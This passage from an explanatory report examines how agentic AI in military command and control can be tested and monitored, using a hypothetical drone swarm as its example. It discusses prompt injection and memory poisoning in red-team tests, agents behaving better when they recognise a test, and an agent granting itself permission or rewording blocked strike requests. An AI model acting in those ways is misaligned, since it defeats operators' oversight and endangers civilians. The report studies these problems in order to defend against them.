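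Fuzzing, a related technique for software that exchanges text, feeds a program large numbers of slightly distorted inputs. Richard and colleagues suggest fuzzing the messages between agents. For example, testers could delete the word "possible" from a report of a possible armed truck and record which agents pass on the error, make it worse or question it.

### Combinations and adversaries

Combinatorial testing covers many conditions with few runs. Suppose testers vary the wind, the traffic, the radio link and the number of working drones, with three settings for each. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen runs include every possible pair of settings, such as a gale with a poor radio link. With ten such conditions there are 59,049 combinations, but about 15 runs can still cover every pair, because each run covers 45 pairs.

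Nine runs would probably reveal any failure that two conditions reliably cause together, but they could miss one that occurs only when a gale, heavy traffic and a poor link coincide. Testing every combination of three conditions takes at least 27 runs. The method assumes that most failures involve only a few conditions. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for agentic systems, but they still propose using the method to vary the design itself, including how the agents are connected and which of them coordinates the others.

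Red teams play the enemy and look for failures that an opponent would cause on purpose. To test the drones, they might put poles under tarpaulins on farm pickups, jam one radio link or plant an instruction in the checkpoint's log. They can also insert false information into an agent's memory and observe how it affects later plans. Richard and colleagues recommend attacking the complete system, because a combination of safe components may be unsafe.

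A red team tests only the attacks it thinks of and has time to try, and an enemy will have more time. Richard and colleagues call red teaming immature for systems of several agents, and found no publicly reported common protocol for it, even at the leading AI companies. If a red team finds nothing in a week, the system may be robust or the team may have lacked skill, so the result is hard to turn into a failure rate.

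### Repeating a run and changing a memory

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. Testers therefore need to repeat the same run many times, with the same model version, tools, settings and initial memory, to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by itself. Without this baseline, they can't tell whether a change in behaviour is more than ordinary variation.

Suppose one version of the command system gets the convoy through in 92 of 100 runs and an updated version in 94. The standard error of that two-percentage-point difference is about 3.6 points, so the update may have changed nothing. Richard and colleagues cite a review that found this problem in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, whose reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

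Averages can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs across 20 scenarios might fail occasionally in all of them, or it might fail every time in one, such as when a convoy arrives at night from an unexpected direction. A commander could plan around a failure confined to one scenario, but only if the testers reported each scenario separately.

To find out why an agent behaves as it does, testers can alter its memory while keeping everything else the same. If the command system has started to ask for strikes at scores below 0.90, testers could delete its note that tree shade once lowered a vehicle's score, repeat the night 20 times, and compare the results with those from runs with the intact memory and with an empty one. If the requests stop without the note, the note probably caused them. Richard and colleagues cite experiments that traced agents' habits to their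 memories in this way.

If a system has 30 notes in memory, testers looking for the one that caused a departure can delete each in turn and run 20 nights without it, which takes 600 runs. This can miss the cause if two notes contain the same lesson, because deleting either one leaves the other in place. Testing every subset of the notes would require more than a billion versions of the memory. Testers can narrow the search if the system labels each note with its source when writing it, but few systems seem to do so.

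### Trying the whole assembly

Tests of single components can't reveal most of the four pathways by which interactions between agents lead to departures. Testers also need trials that combine all six drones, the command agents, real radios and the officers who will use the system. Such a trial could reveal that the artillery plan clears shells to pass through the drones' airspace at 06:00, even though the artillery and drone plans each pass their own tests.

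Testers can learn more from these trials by planting faults. They might insert a false report of "six armed lorries" at one handover between agents, then trace whether the next agent queries it, repeats it or treats it as confirmed. Richard and colleagues point to an existing list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, which testers could use as a checklist.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, and a successful trial applies only to the team that took part in it. Richard and colleagues quote the warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The approval should therefore be reopened whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes. If an ally's drones join the six, for example, it should be reopened even if the ally has already certified its drones.

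Staged fielding extends the trial into real operations while limiting harm. The drones could first patrol the road unarmed, with their software recording every shot it would have taken. In the next stage they would carry weapons, but an operator would have to approve each shot. They would fire without approval only in a later stage, perhaps at first on a road with no clinic or village nearby.

Introducing a drone system in stages exposes it to real weather, drivers and enemies, which no simulator fully reproduces. However, an early stage can't reveal everything about a later one. Testers can't learn from unarmed drones how drivers behave after the first strike, and when an operator refuses a bad shot, testers don't see what would have followed it. The enemy can also study the drones during the early stages.

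### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

All these methods require an argument that a system's behaviour in testing indicates how it will behave in the field. Richard and colleagues examined how well that argument holds for agentic systems in command and control. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and worked out the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions, all of which agentic systems weaken. The examples in the table apply these assumptions to the supply road.

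| What established tests assume | How the command system could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | Moving a repair team and moving the convoy's only escort both count as "move one unit" |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It looks for its own sources and finds an expired instruction |
| The connected tools and systems are known in advance | An ally's drones join the network at 02:00 |
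| Repeated runs are independent trials of a stable process | It remembers the previous run |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | It collects 60 nights of notes under the same version number |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities at 04:40 |
| Components behave together much as they did alone | One agent receives another's summary instead of the tester's clean report |
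| A person can notice bad behaviour and stop it in time | It makes 40 proposals an hour, and the officer approves them all |

Some of these assumptions do not fully hold for conventional weapons either, since a radar behaves differently when another is nearby. But an agent can undermine all eight in one night, so a programme could complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting what the system will do in the field.

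The review is limited to published practice, so it may miss solutions already found in classified programmes, as well as informal know-how that is rarely written down. The researchers also drew their interviewees from their personal contacts. The most important limitation is that Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and instead inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and the descriptions of tests. For some assumptions that inference is almost enough, because an agent with a new memory is plainly not the agent that the testers examined. How much this changes behaviour in practice is less certain, and only experiments could settle it.

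### The claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot justify a broad claim such as "the command system follows its orders". They think narrower claims could be justified if the methods mature, and they propose ten. None of the ten covers the eighth assumption, human supervision, because testing it requires experiments on people, which were outside the scope of their review.

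Testers can limit a claim about an agent to a particular role and set of conditions. They might show that it can choose among six patrol routes on a particular road in winds of up to 40 km/h, without claiming anything about air defence. Makers of self-driving cars already test this way, sampling from a declared range of weather, roads and speeds. The approach works less well in war, because an enemy will try to push the system outside the range its makers declared.

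Tests can check the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Suppose a convoy gets through, but the agent twice requested a strike beside a clinic and a separate program blocked it both times. A test that recorded only the convoy's arrival would count the mission as a success. Catching such cases requires reviewing long records of messages and actions, and developers increasingly use other language models to judge them.

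These model judges also need testing. In one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model judges better suited to sorting records for closer examination than to certifying a system.

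The best-supported claim is probably that a separate program will block certain actions. Engineers can sometimes prove that a short program never releases a weapon inside a protected zone around a clinic, provided the map and position are correct. They can't prove this about a language model. The proof also requires a precisely stated rule, such as "no release within 300 metres", so it can't cover an order like "keep the road clear for the convoy".

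Tests can also give evidence of how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. This does not make the agent reliable, but a commander can use it to judge whether to expect much the same plan each time or quite different ones.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Even if every assumption held, tests could not show that a breach will never occur. Suppose the drones complete 3,000 simulated nights without breaking the ROE. If their true breach rate were p per night, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

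(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

A higher breach rate would have produced at least one breach in more than 95% of such test series. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Average number of breaches this allows in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
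| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Flying one swarm on 3,000 real nights would take more than eight years, so most of the runs have to be simulated. With one breach in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the breach rate rises to about 1 in 630, and testers would need roughly 4,700 runs with only one breach to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. If engineers correct the fault, the earlier runs were on a slightly different system, so a cautious tester would start again.

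The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 nights consist of 300 scenarios run ten times each, and a given scenario either always or never leads to a breach. Only the 300 scenarios then count, so the bound is 1 in 100. Repeated runs are useful for measuring variation, but testers can't count each one as a new scenario.

Finally, the bound holds only if the missions resemble the tests. Suppose the simulator contains no dust storms, real dust storms occur on 5% of nights, and the drones break the ROE on one in ten of those nights. Dust storms alone would then produce a breach rate of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 50 breaches in 10,000 missions, five times the supposed upper bound. The 3,000 clean runs would still be valid evidence, but only about missions without dust storms.

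The bound may be too pessimistic because it ignores everything known about the design. This concern is reasonable if a proven program blocks weapon release near the clinic, since confidence in that program does not depend on the number of runs. The concern is weaker for behaviour that emerges from interactions, because knowledge of the parts is a poor guide to it and the runs may be most of the evidence.

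### Agents that recognise a test

Tests may also mislead if an agent behaves better when it recognises them. A language model could identify a simulated night from round numbers, an oddly tidy map or an attack that begins soon after the exercise does. It might then follow the ROE only in the test, like the system that learned only to avoid the umpire's penalties. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which may be a sign of this behaviour.

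Tests can still expose an agent that recognises most of them, but they can become worthless if it recognises nearly all of them. Suppose an agent breaks the ROE on 1% of the nights it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of 3,000 test nights, the other 600 should produce about six breaches, and the testers will notice the problem. If it recognises 99.9%, only three nights remain, and the tests will almost certainly show no breaches. The agent would then commit about 100 breaches over 10,000 nights of real missions.

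Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of one. If breaches become more common as the signs disappear, the results from the obvious tests are unreliable. Using recorded data from real nights of operations should make a test harder to recognise. Connecting the agent to live reports while human staff run the operation should also help, at least until the agent's inputs show that none of its orders take effect.

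No published study seems to have measured whether military command systems can recognise when they are being tested. The drones' classifier is less likely to do so than a language-model agent, because it only scores pictures and has no text about testing to learn from. The British ministry favours simulation partly because satellites can observe live tests, but a language-model agent may recognise a simulated test more easily than a live one.

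### When test results expire

A correct test result can become wrong within two months, and one cause is the agent's memory. In a scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, a system keeps a naval task group's map up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences and observations without distinguishing between them, and those inferences shape what it does next. Because the software has not changed, nobody orders a new test.

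The directive requires monitoring for changes in the design or the operational environment that call for more testing. A new radio or a new region would clearly count. It is less clear whether 60 nights of notes in the command system's memory would, since no engineer changed the design. Testers could check the system with an empty memory, with 30 nights of notes and with 60, but they would still have to guess what it will learn from the next enemy.

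New tools and connections can also invalidate a test result. An agent that was safe when it could only read the checkpoint's log may not be safe once it can command the barrier. The enemy will change as well. If gunmen learn that the classifier reacts to long objects under tarpaulins, they may hide their weapons in vegetable crates instead. Farmers would still use tarpaulins, so more of the vehicles above the threshold would be unarmed, even though the drones' software had not changed.

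Wiping an agent's memory every evening would keep it closer to the version that passed the tests, but would also erase any useful experience it had gained. Richard and colleagues discuss several alternatives. Engineers could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of inputs from real missions and compare its decisions with those of the deployed system. Authorities could approve a limited range of changes in advance, as American regulators do for medical devices, or require a new approval when behaviour shifts by more than a set amount. They could also give every test result an expiry date and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

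Nobody yet knows where to set these limits. A monthly expiry date might be too strict for a route planner and far too lenient for drones facing an enemy who changes tactics every week. Frequent updates add to the testing workload, and the British ministry expects that some systems may need them within hours or even minutes. Testing in simulation could perhaps keep up, but live trials of the whole assembly could not. If a computer simulates an eight-hour night in five minutes, 100 computers can complete 3,000 nights in two and a half hours.

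A supplier whose contract ends at delivery has little reason to keep testing. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* recommends redesigning British contracts to fit how AI works and building up a market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms.

### Who is left to do the testing

In the United States, the demand for testing is growing while the main office that oversees it has shrunk. That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks weapons independently of the programmes trying to field them. Under the directive, it develops standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards.

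On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to reorganise. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies this by describing some of the office's functions as redundant and an obstacle to fielding weapons quickly. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports an expected saving of $300 million a year.

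The office also relied on outside analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank funded by the Pentagon. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's tasks for the office. At least some of this work seems to have resumed, because a 2026 government audit described the institute as supplying analysis and managing test data.

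That audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes the finding that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, which commanders cannot plan around.

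Outsiders will also learn less about weapons testing, because the Pentagon was ending its public reports on it, as Terrill (2026) reported in August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The staff shortage extends to offices that deal specifically with AI. By February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

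The test office reviews only major programmes and others that it selects, and it shortened its list in 2025, so a swarm like the one on the supply road could easily escape independent oversight. The armed service that bought the swarm would still have to analyse emergent behaviour, because the directive's duties apply whether or not the office oversees the programme. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of smaller and classified programmes. Without that requirement, a low-cost swarm may be examined only by its developers and people in a hurry to use it.

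Supporters of the cuts can argue that slow testing also leads to deaths if it keeps useful weapons from troops who need them. Steckler accepts that testing needs modernising but warns against cutting it drastically, and recommends investing in red teams and test environments. Weak testing could slow the adoption of AI, because soldiers will make little use of systems they don't trust.

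## Detecting and stopping departures during operations

Some departures will get past every test, so software and people also have to catch them during operations by comparing the system's behaviour with a standard. The orders in the drone case provide a clear standard for some limits and a vague one for others.

### Limits that software can check

Suppose the rules of engagement (ROE) for the six drones also allow only the smaller of two warheads. Software could then compare the following:

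| Limit | What software can compare | What still needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Place: no shot within 300 metres of the clinic | The target's position and the map | Nothing, if both are accurate |
| Time: guard the road until 06:00 | The clock and the set time | Nothing, unless the plan no longer fits |
| Weapon: the smaller warhead only | The type of warhead selected | Nothing |
| Confidence: at least 90% | The classifier's score and 0.90 | Nothing, if the score is well calibrated |
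| Hostile intent | Speed, direction, visible weapons | Whether the men in the pickup mean to attack |
| Proportionality | The blast radius and the number of people nearby | Whether the harm would be excessive for the military gain |
| Purpose: the convoy gets through | The convoy's position | Whether an action will help it |

Software can check place, time, weapon and confidence by comparing numbers or labels, but it can't check hostile intent, proportionality or purpose this way because it can measure only signs of them.

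Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes a similar distinction for an office assistant that sends email and moves money. A program needs only a running total to enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient. To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to strangers, it has to recognise personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. A strict setting blocks harmless emails, while a lenient one lets forbidden emails through. Ray shows that the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, and that no combination of programs using the same information can beat that limit. If the only evidence about a pickup is one photograph, adding more programs to examine it can't overcome the limit, but adding a photograph from the other side of the road might.

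A program that can only block actions can prevent a shot near the clinic, but it can't make the convoy arrive or keep a drone over the road. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When a payment goes out, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come, so blocking payments to enforce the rule would also block those that would have been confirmed. Such programs therefore suit the ROE, which mostly forbid things, better than the plan and the commander's intent, which mostly require things.

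### One rule as an executable check

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. The clinic rule could look like this:

```
rule @protect_clinic
trigger release_weapon
check !target_known_to_be_beyond_clinic(315)
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Whenever the drone's software commands a weapon release, the program cancels it unless the target is known to be more than 315 metres from the clinic. The extra 15 metres allow for errors in the position fix.

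If the rule blocked only shots at targets "known to be within 315 metres", a drone that had lost its position fix could fire anywhere. The 90% threshold needs a separate rule, because an *AgentSpec* rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold. A combined rule would block only shots that broke both limits.

A rule can stop an action, require a person to inspect it, make the language model reconsider it, or start a different action. In tests by Wang and colleagues, hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, all hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks, and all the traffic violations tested in driving software. The checks took milliseconds.

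When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot tasks, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. An officer who uses a model to translate the ROE into rules should therefore look mainly for missing rules.

### The ethical governor and its successors

The idea predates language-model agents. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and his students built a prototype "ethical governor" and ran it in simulation. It sat between a robot's weapons and the software that chose the robot's actions. It stored the laws of war and the ROE as logical formulas, one of which forbade attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark.

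The governor allowed a lethal action only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation under the rules of engagement required it. It then searched for the weapon and firing position that would cause the least collateral damage. The design depended on the robot already being able to tell fighters from civilians and measure its own certainty, which is the hardest part of the problem. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

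Newer tools also place a separate program between an agent's choice and its action, but most of them govern software agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds rules about the order of actions, such as "no strike request before an officer has confirmed the target". It enforces them as the model writes its output, so the model never produces a forbidden request. Across several benchmarks, the agents followed the rules in 100% of cases with no loss of task performance.

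*MetaAct* (2026) derives rules from an agent's failures. A language model picks a rule type from a fixed list and fills in the details. A compiler turns the result into a program, which is then tested on replays of earlier runs. The method can't prevent a failure that fits none of the listed types. A military would also have to let the agent fail first, presumably in simulation.

Richard and colleagues describe "behavioral contracts" for behaviour that no program can guarantee. An agent satisfies a contract if it complies with at least a stated probability. For example, a contract might require the command system to report at least 99% of changes of plan. A monitor can measure the reporting rate, but the contract doesn't prevent the system from leaving the other 1% unreported.

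### Breaches that no single action reveals

A program that examines one action at a time can miss a breach that builds up over several. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that arranges medical evacuation flights:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
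2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It amends the cargo list, whose free text now mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each step is permissible by itself, but together the steps put ammunition on an aircraft that carries a protected emblem. Whether this amounts to perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish. The researchers' software therefore blocks the crossing based only on the objective facts.

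The software uses three monitors, which check places, times and text against the same log of events. Before an action takes effect, the software applies it to a copy of its model of the world and checks the result. The researchers tested different combinations of monitors on nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences of actions.

| Monitoring | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate sequences blocked |
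|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The best pair | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, blocking only definite breaches | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, also blocking suspected breaches | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A check on each action, with no memory of earlier ones | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The researchers designed the attacks themselves, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They also generated 400 random variations, which exposed a fault in an earlier version of the software. That version refused all 33 legitimate cases of one type because it looked up permissions under the wrong name. The final version made no errors on the variations.

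Kekatos and colleagues then measured how much the monitors reduced mission success. In 400 simulated missions, a planner had to get an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility as part of the evacuation. Without the monitors, it always delivered the record but broke the rules in 77% of missions. The monitors prevented every violation but reduced deliveries to 85%. The planner recovered from a refusal in about four cases out of five, usually by choosing another facility or obtaining the missing permission. In the 60 missions it abandoned, no permitted facility was within reach.

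The planner in those missions was a simple program with no knowledge of the rules, so the 77% figure is weak evidence about language models. In a smaller trial with a language model and a planted malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. The text monitor searches for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could defeat it by describing the ammunition differently.

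The researchers also found two gaps in their own software. Three tools could put a casualty's record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check, and the agent could grant itself the permission it needed. They closed the second gap by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any issued by the agent.

Both gaps could appear on the supply road. A block on the drones' own weapons won't prevent a strike if the command system can send a target's coordinates to the artillery. The agent can get around a rule that every strike needs approval if it can fill in the approval field itself. Engineers can test for the first gap by attempting a forbidden strike through every tool that could lead to one.

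### A simple controller as a backup

When a safety system blocks a command to a moving aircraft, it must supply another in its place. Runtime assurance does this by pairing a complex controller with a simpler, verified one, which takes over when a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the complex controller was a human. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor's radio calls had no effect. The collision-avoidance system then levelled the aircraft's wings and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

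The simplest version of the method, as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets it out, predicts where the next command would take the aircraft:

command carried out = the main controller's command if the predicted state is safe, and the backup command otherwise

"Safe" means being within the limit and still able to stay there. Suppose the artillery is using the airspace next to the supply road, and a drone flies towards it at 30 metres per second. If the drone can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop. At that speed, a drone 50 metres from the boundary can no longer avoid crossing it. If the software checks once a second, the backup has to take over at 120 metres, because the drone could travel another 30 metres before the next check.

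The program should also apply the clinic rule using the target's predicted distance from the clinic at impact. Suppose a truck 500 metres from the clinic is driving towards it at 15 metres per second, and a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. The shot passes the check at launch, but the truck will be only 200 metres from the clinic when the missile hits the truck.

A major advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers don't have to verify the complex controller to the same standard. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't have to repeat the safety proof when that controller changes. So the developers could update the drones' AI every week and keep the same backup. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If a tailwind reduced the drone's braking to 3 metres per second every second, it would need 150 metres to stop and would cross the boundary.

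The method suits flight limits because engineers can measure the relevant quantity, predict it from physics, and find a backup command that keeps it within bounds. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, express one limit as the distance between two aircraft minus 30 metres, which must never fall below zero. The commander's intent can't be expressed this way, because no instrument measures whether the convoy will get through and nobody can calculate how drivers and gunmen will behave in twenty minutes. There is also no backup command that always serves the intent, since flying home and staying can both be wrong when the convoy is late.

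### Watching for unusual behaviour

When a limit cannot be written as a rule, software can compare a system's current behaviour with its usual behaviour. The repeated runs from testing provide the baseline. Testers then choose how to measure deviation and how much of it triggers an alarm.

Suppose they sort the command system's actions on ordinary nights into four types.

| Action | Usual share | Tonight |
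|---|---|---|
| Move a drone | 60% | 50% |
| Ask for a report | 25% | 20% |
| Send a message to a unit | 10% | 10% |
| Request a strike | 5% | 20% |

A simple measure of deviation is the sum of the increases, which is 15 percentage points tonight. If that sum stayed below 8 points on 95 of 100 ordinary nights, the testers might set the alarm threshold at 8. Tonight would then trigger an alarm, and so would about one ordinary night in 20.

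Tracking the proportions of different types of decision can give a warning before any rule is broken. In a simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), decisions fell into eight types, one of them prohibited. The proportions among the permitted types shifted first, and the prohibited type became too common only later. A monitor that compared all the proportions with the expected ones gave a median warning of 65 steps, against 12 for one that counted prohibited decisions. Both raised false alarms in at most 5% of normal runs.

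The experiment guaranteed early signs, but a real departure might not produce any. Each step also contained 400 decisions. A command system that makes 40 proposals an hour would take ten hours to produce that many, and the night on the supply road would be over by then.

Other monitors work faster. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that a monitor with adaptive thresholds detected goal drift in about 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. It also had a lower false-positive rate (under 1% versus 4.5%).

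A change of orders can look like a departure. If the commander tells the system to concentrate on armed trucks, strike requests should rise. *MI9* (2025) therefore compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline for its current goal. It adopts a new baseline only when the goal has changed and the new behaviour fits the new goal, and it also checks for attempts to manipulate the goal.

Adapting the baseline can hide gradual drift. If the software recalculates "usual" from the previous night and the system drifts by one percentage point a night, it will have moved 20 points after 20 nights without reaching the threshold of 8. Monitoring also cannot detect a fault that was already present when testers recorded the baseline, and it does not help much against a single fatal shot, since one action barely changes the proportions.

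An alarm shows that an agent's behaviour has changed but not why, and drift can look just like initiative. The officer on duty therefore needs to know which reports, notes and tools the agent used before the change. Richard and colleagues recommend logging these, but caution that a log shows only what the agent consulted, not which item caused the change. Replays can help isolate the cause, but an officer may have only minutes.

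Correctly diagnosing a departure is not enough to fix it. If the cause is a false report of armed lorries, the officer can delete the report, but the agent may already have copied it into a summary that another agent used to plan a patrol. Richard and colleagues find that current systems often fail to correct such copies, and that harm can accumulate during the correction. They also suggest that few deployed systems monitor for drift.

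### Ten departures among 10,000 actions

When departures are rare, even an accurate monitor is tiresome to use. Suppose the drones and their command system take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are departures. A monitor that catches 95% of the departures and wrongly flags 2% of the other actions would raise about 200 false alarms a day, along with nine or ten correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
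|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Other actions | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

About one alarm in 22 is real. If an officer needs five minutes to examine each one, reviewing a day's alarms takes more than 17 hours. If the software blocks every flagged action instead, it stops about 200 legitimate actions a day, and some of those blocks may cause departures from the plan.

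Published error rates can be much worse than 2%. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a statistical model that predicted how an agent's run would develop caught 94.7% of runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A language model used as a judge caught 52.6% of the violating runs and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Giving the judge three steps of context raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

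These rates apply to whole runs. If they also held for single actions, the statistical model would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms a day in the drone case, and the judge without context would produce about 3,800.

For half of its alarms to be real, a monitor that catches 95% of departures can wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 ordinary actions. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more departures.

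If a second check on flagged actions clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 20 false alarms and 9 real ones remain. Reaching those rates requires new information, such as another drone's photograph, because a second program that uses the same data as the first will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The commander can also reserve human attention for the most dangerous actions. If 40 of the 10,000 actions are strike requests, a 2% error rate produces less than one false alarm a day from those requests. The officer could examine each alarm thoroughly, while software logs unusual patrol routes for review in the morning.

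All these figures hold only if the system behaves the same way with the monitor as without it. As Ray points out, blocking an action can change what an agent proposes next. An agent that receives a refusal may request the same strike in different words, so testers should measure error rates with blocking switched on.

### What a supervisor can do in time

An alarm is useful only if an operator can notice it, work out what the drones are doing and send a command before they fire.

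Richard and colleagues reviewed research on people who supervise automated vehicles and other machines. The time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of success and often mattered more than experience. More automation usually improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and recovered worse when the automation failed. Performance also declined when one person had to watch several machines under time pressure.

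The designers can make more time for the operator by having the drone wait for approval instead of firing unless someone objects, so that a slow response doesn't result in a shot. At 02:00, with the convoy hours away, waiting a minute to fire at a distant truck will usually do little harm. The same delay could do great harm if the truck is about to reach the convoy.

Davidovic raises the problem of a language-model agent deciding for itself when to seek human input. Such an agent may never request input when it is confident but wrong. A separate program can avoid this by sending every strike request to an officer, however confident the agent is.

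Approval can still become a formality. If the system makes 40 proposals an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check only half of them, even while doing nothing else. Richard and colleagues warn that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. A 99% approval rate could therefore result from an excellent system or an inattentive officer.

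One recommendation is to record when operators reject a proposal and why. Headquarters could also insert some false proposals, such as a strike 250 metres from a clinic, with weapon release disabled. An officer who rejects 19 of 20 false proposals is probably paying attention, while one who rejects only 4 probably isn't. There can't be many false proposals because they add to the workload.

Explanations from the system help in some tasks, but the research that Richard and colleagues reviewed also found that they can increase over-reliance, for instance by making a wrong recommendation seem more plausible, so they are not a dependable remedy. An officer also needs independent information. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold fire but lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have given it a reason to do so.

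### When the radio link fails

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that can't keep an engagement within the intended limits must end it or get further input from the operator. A weapon without a radio link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

A weapon can end an engagement and continue its mission. For example, a drone can stop attacking a truck and still watch the road. The directive does not prescribe what a weapon should do after losing its communications link, so someone has to choose a fallback for the mission, and each option has a drawback.

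| Fallback | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue under the same limits, including firing | The convoy keeps its protection | Nobody can correct a mistake or pass on new orders |
| Keep patrolling but hold fire | The drones can still record what happens | An armed truck may reach the convoy |
| Fly home | No armed drone stays out unsupervised | The enemy can clear the road of drones with a jammer |
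| Land immediately | The drone quickly stops being a danger in the air | The enemy may capture it |

The designers can combine these responses. The drones might hold fire at once, keep patrolling for ten minutes while they try to reconnect, and then fly home. But if the link fails for only three of the six, those three will leave while the others spread out to cover the gaps, so testers need to try partial failures as well.

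A drone with a broken link also cannot receive an order to stop. Designers can deal with this by making permission to fire expire unless headquarters renews it, perhaps every ten minutes. A drone out of contact would then lose permission automatically. The evacuation software by Kekatos and colleagues has similar time windows and blocks any launch whose clearance is too old.

Monitoring software at headquarters can no longer track the drones when the link fails, so the most important checks have to run on board. This is feasible for simple rules. Checking the rules in the evacuation tests took about five millionths of a second per event on a current Apple processor. A language model used to judge intent needs far more computing power and may not fit on a small drone.

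### When stopping is dangerous

The Department of Defense requires that its AI systems can be switched off if they show unintended behaviour. Switching a system off is usually the cautious choice for a drone circling an empty road, but it may be the most dangerous choice in missile defence.

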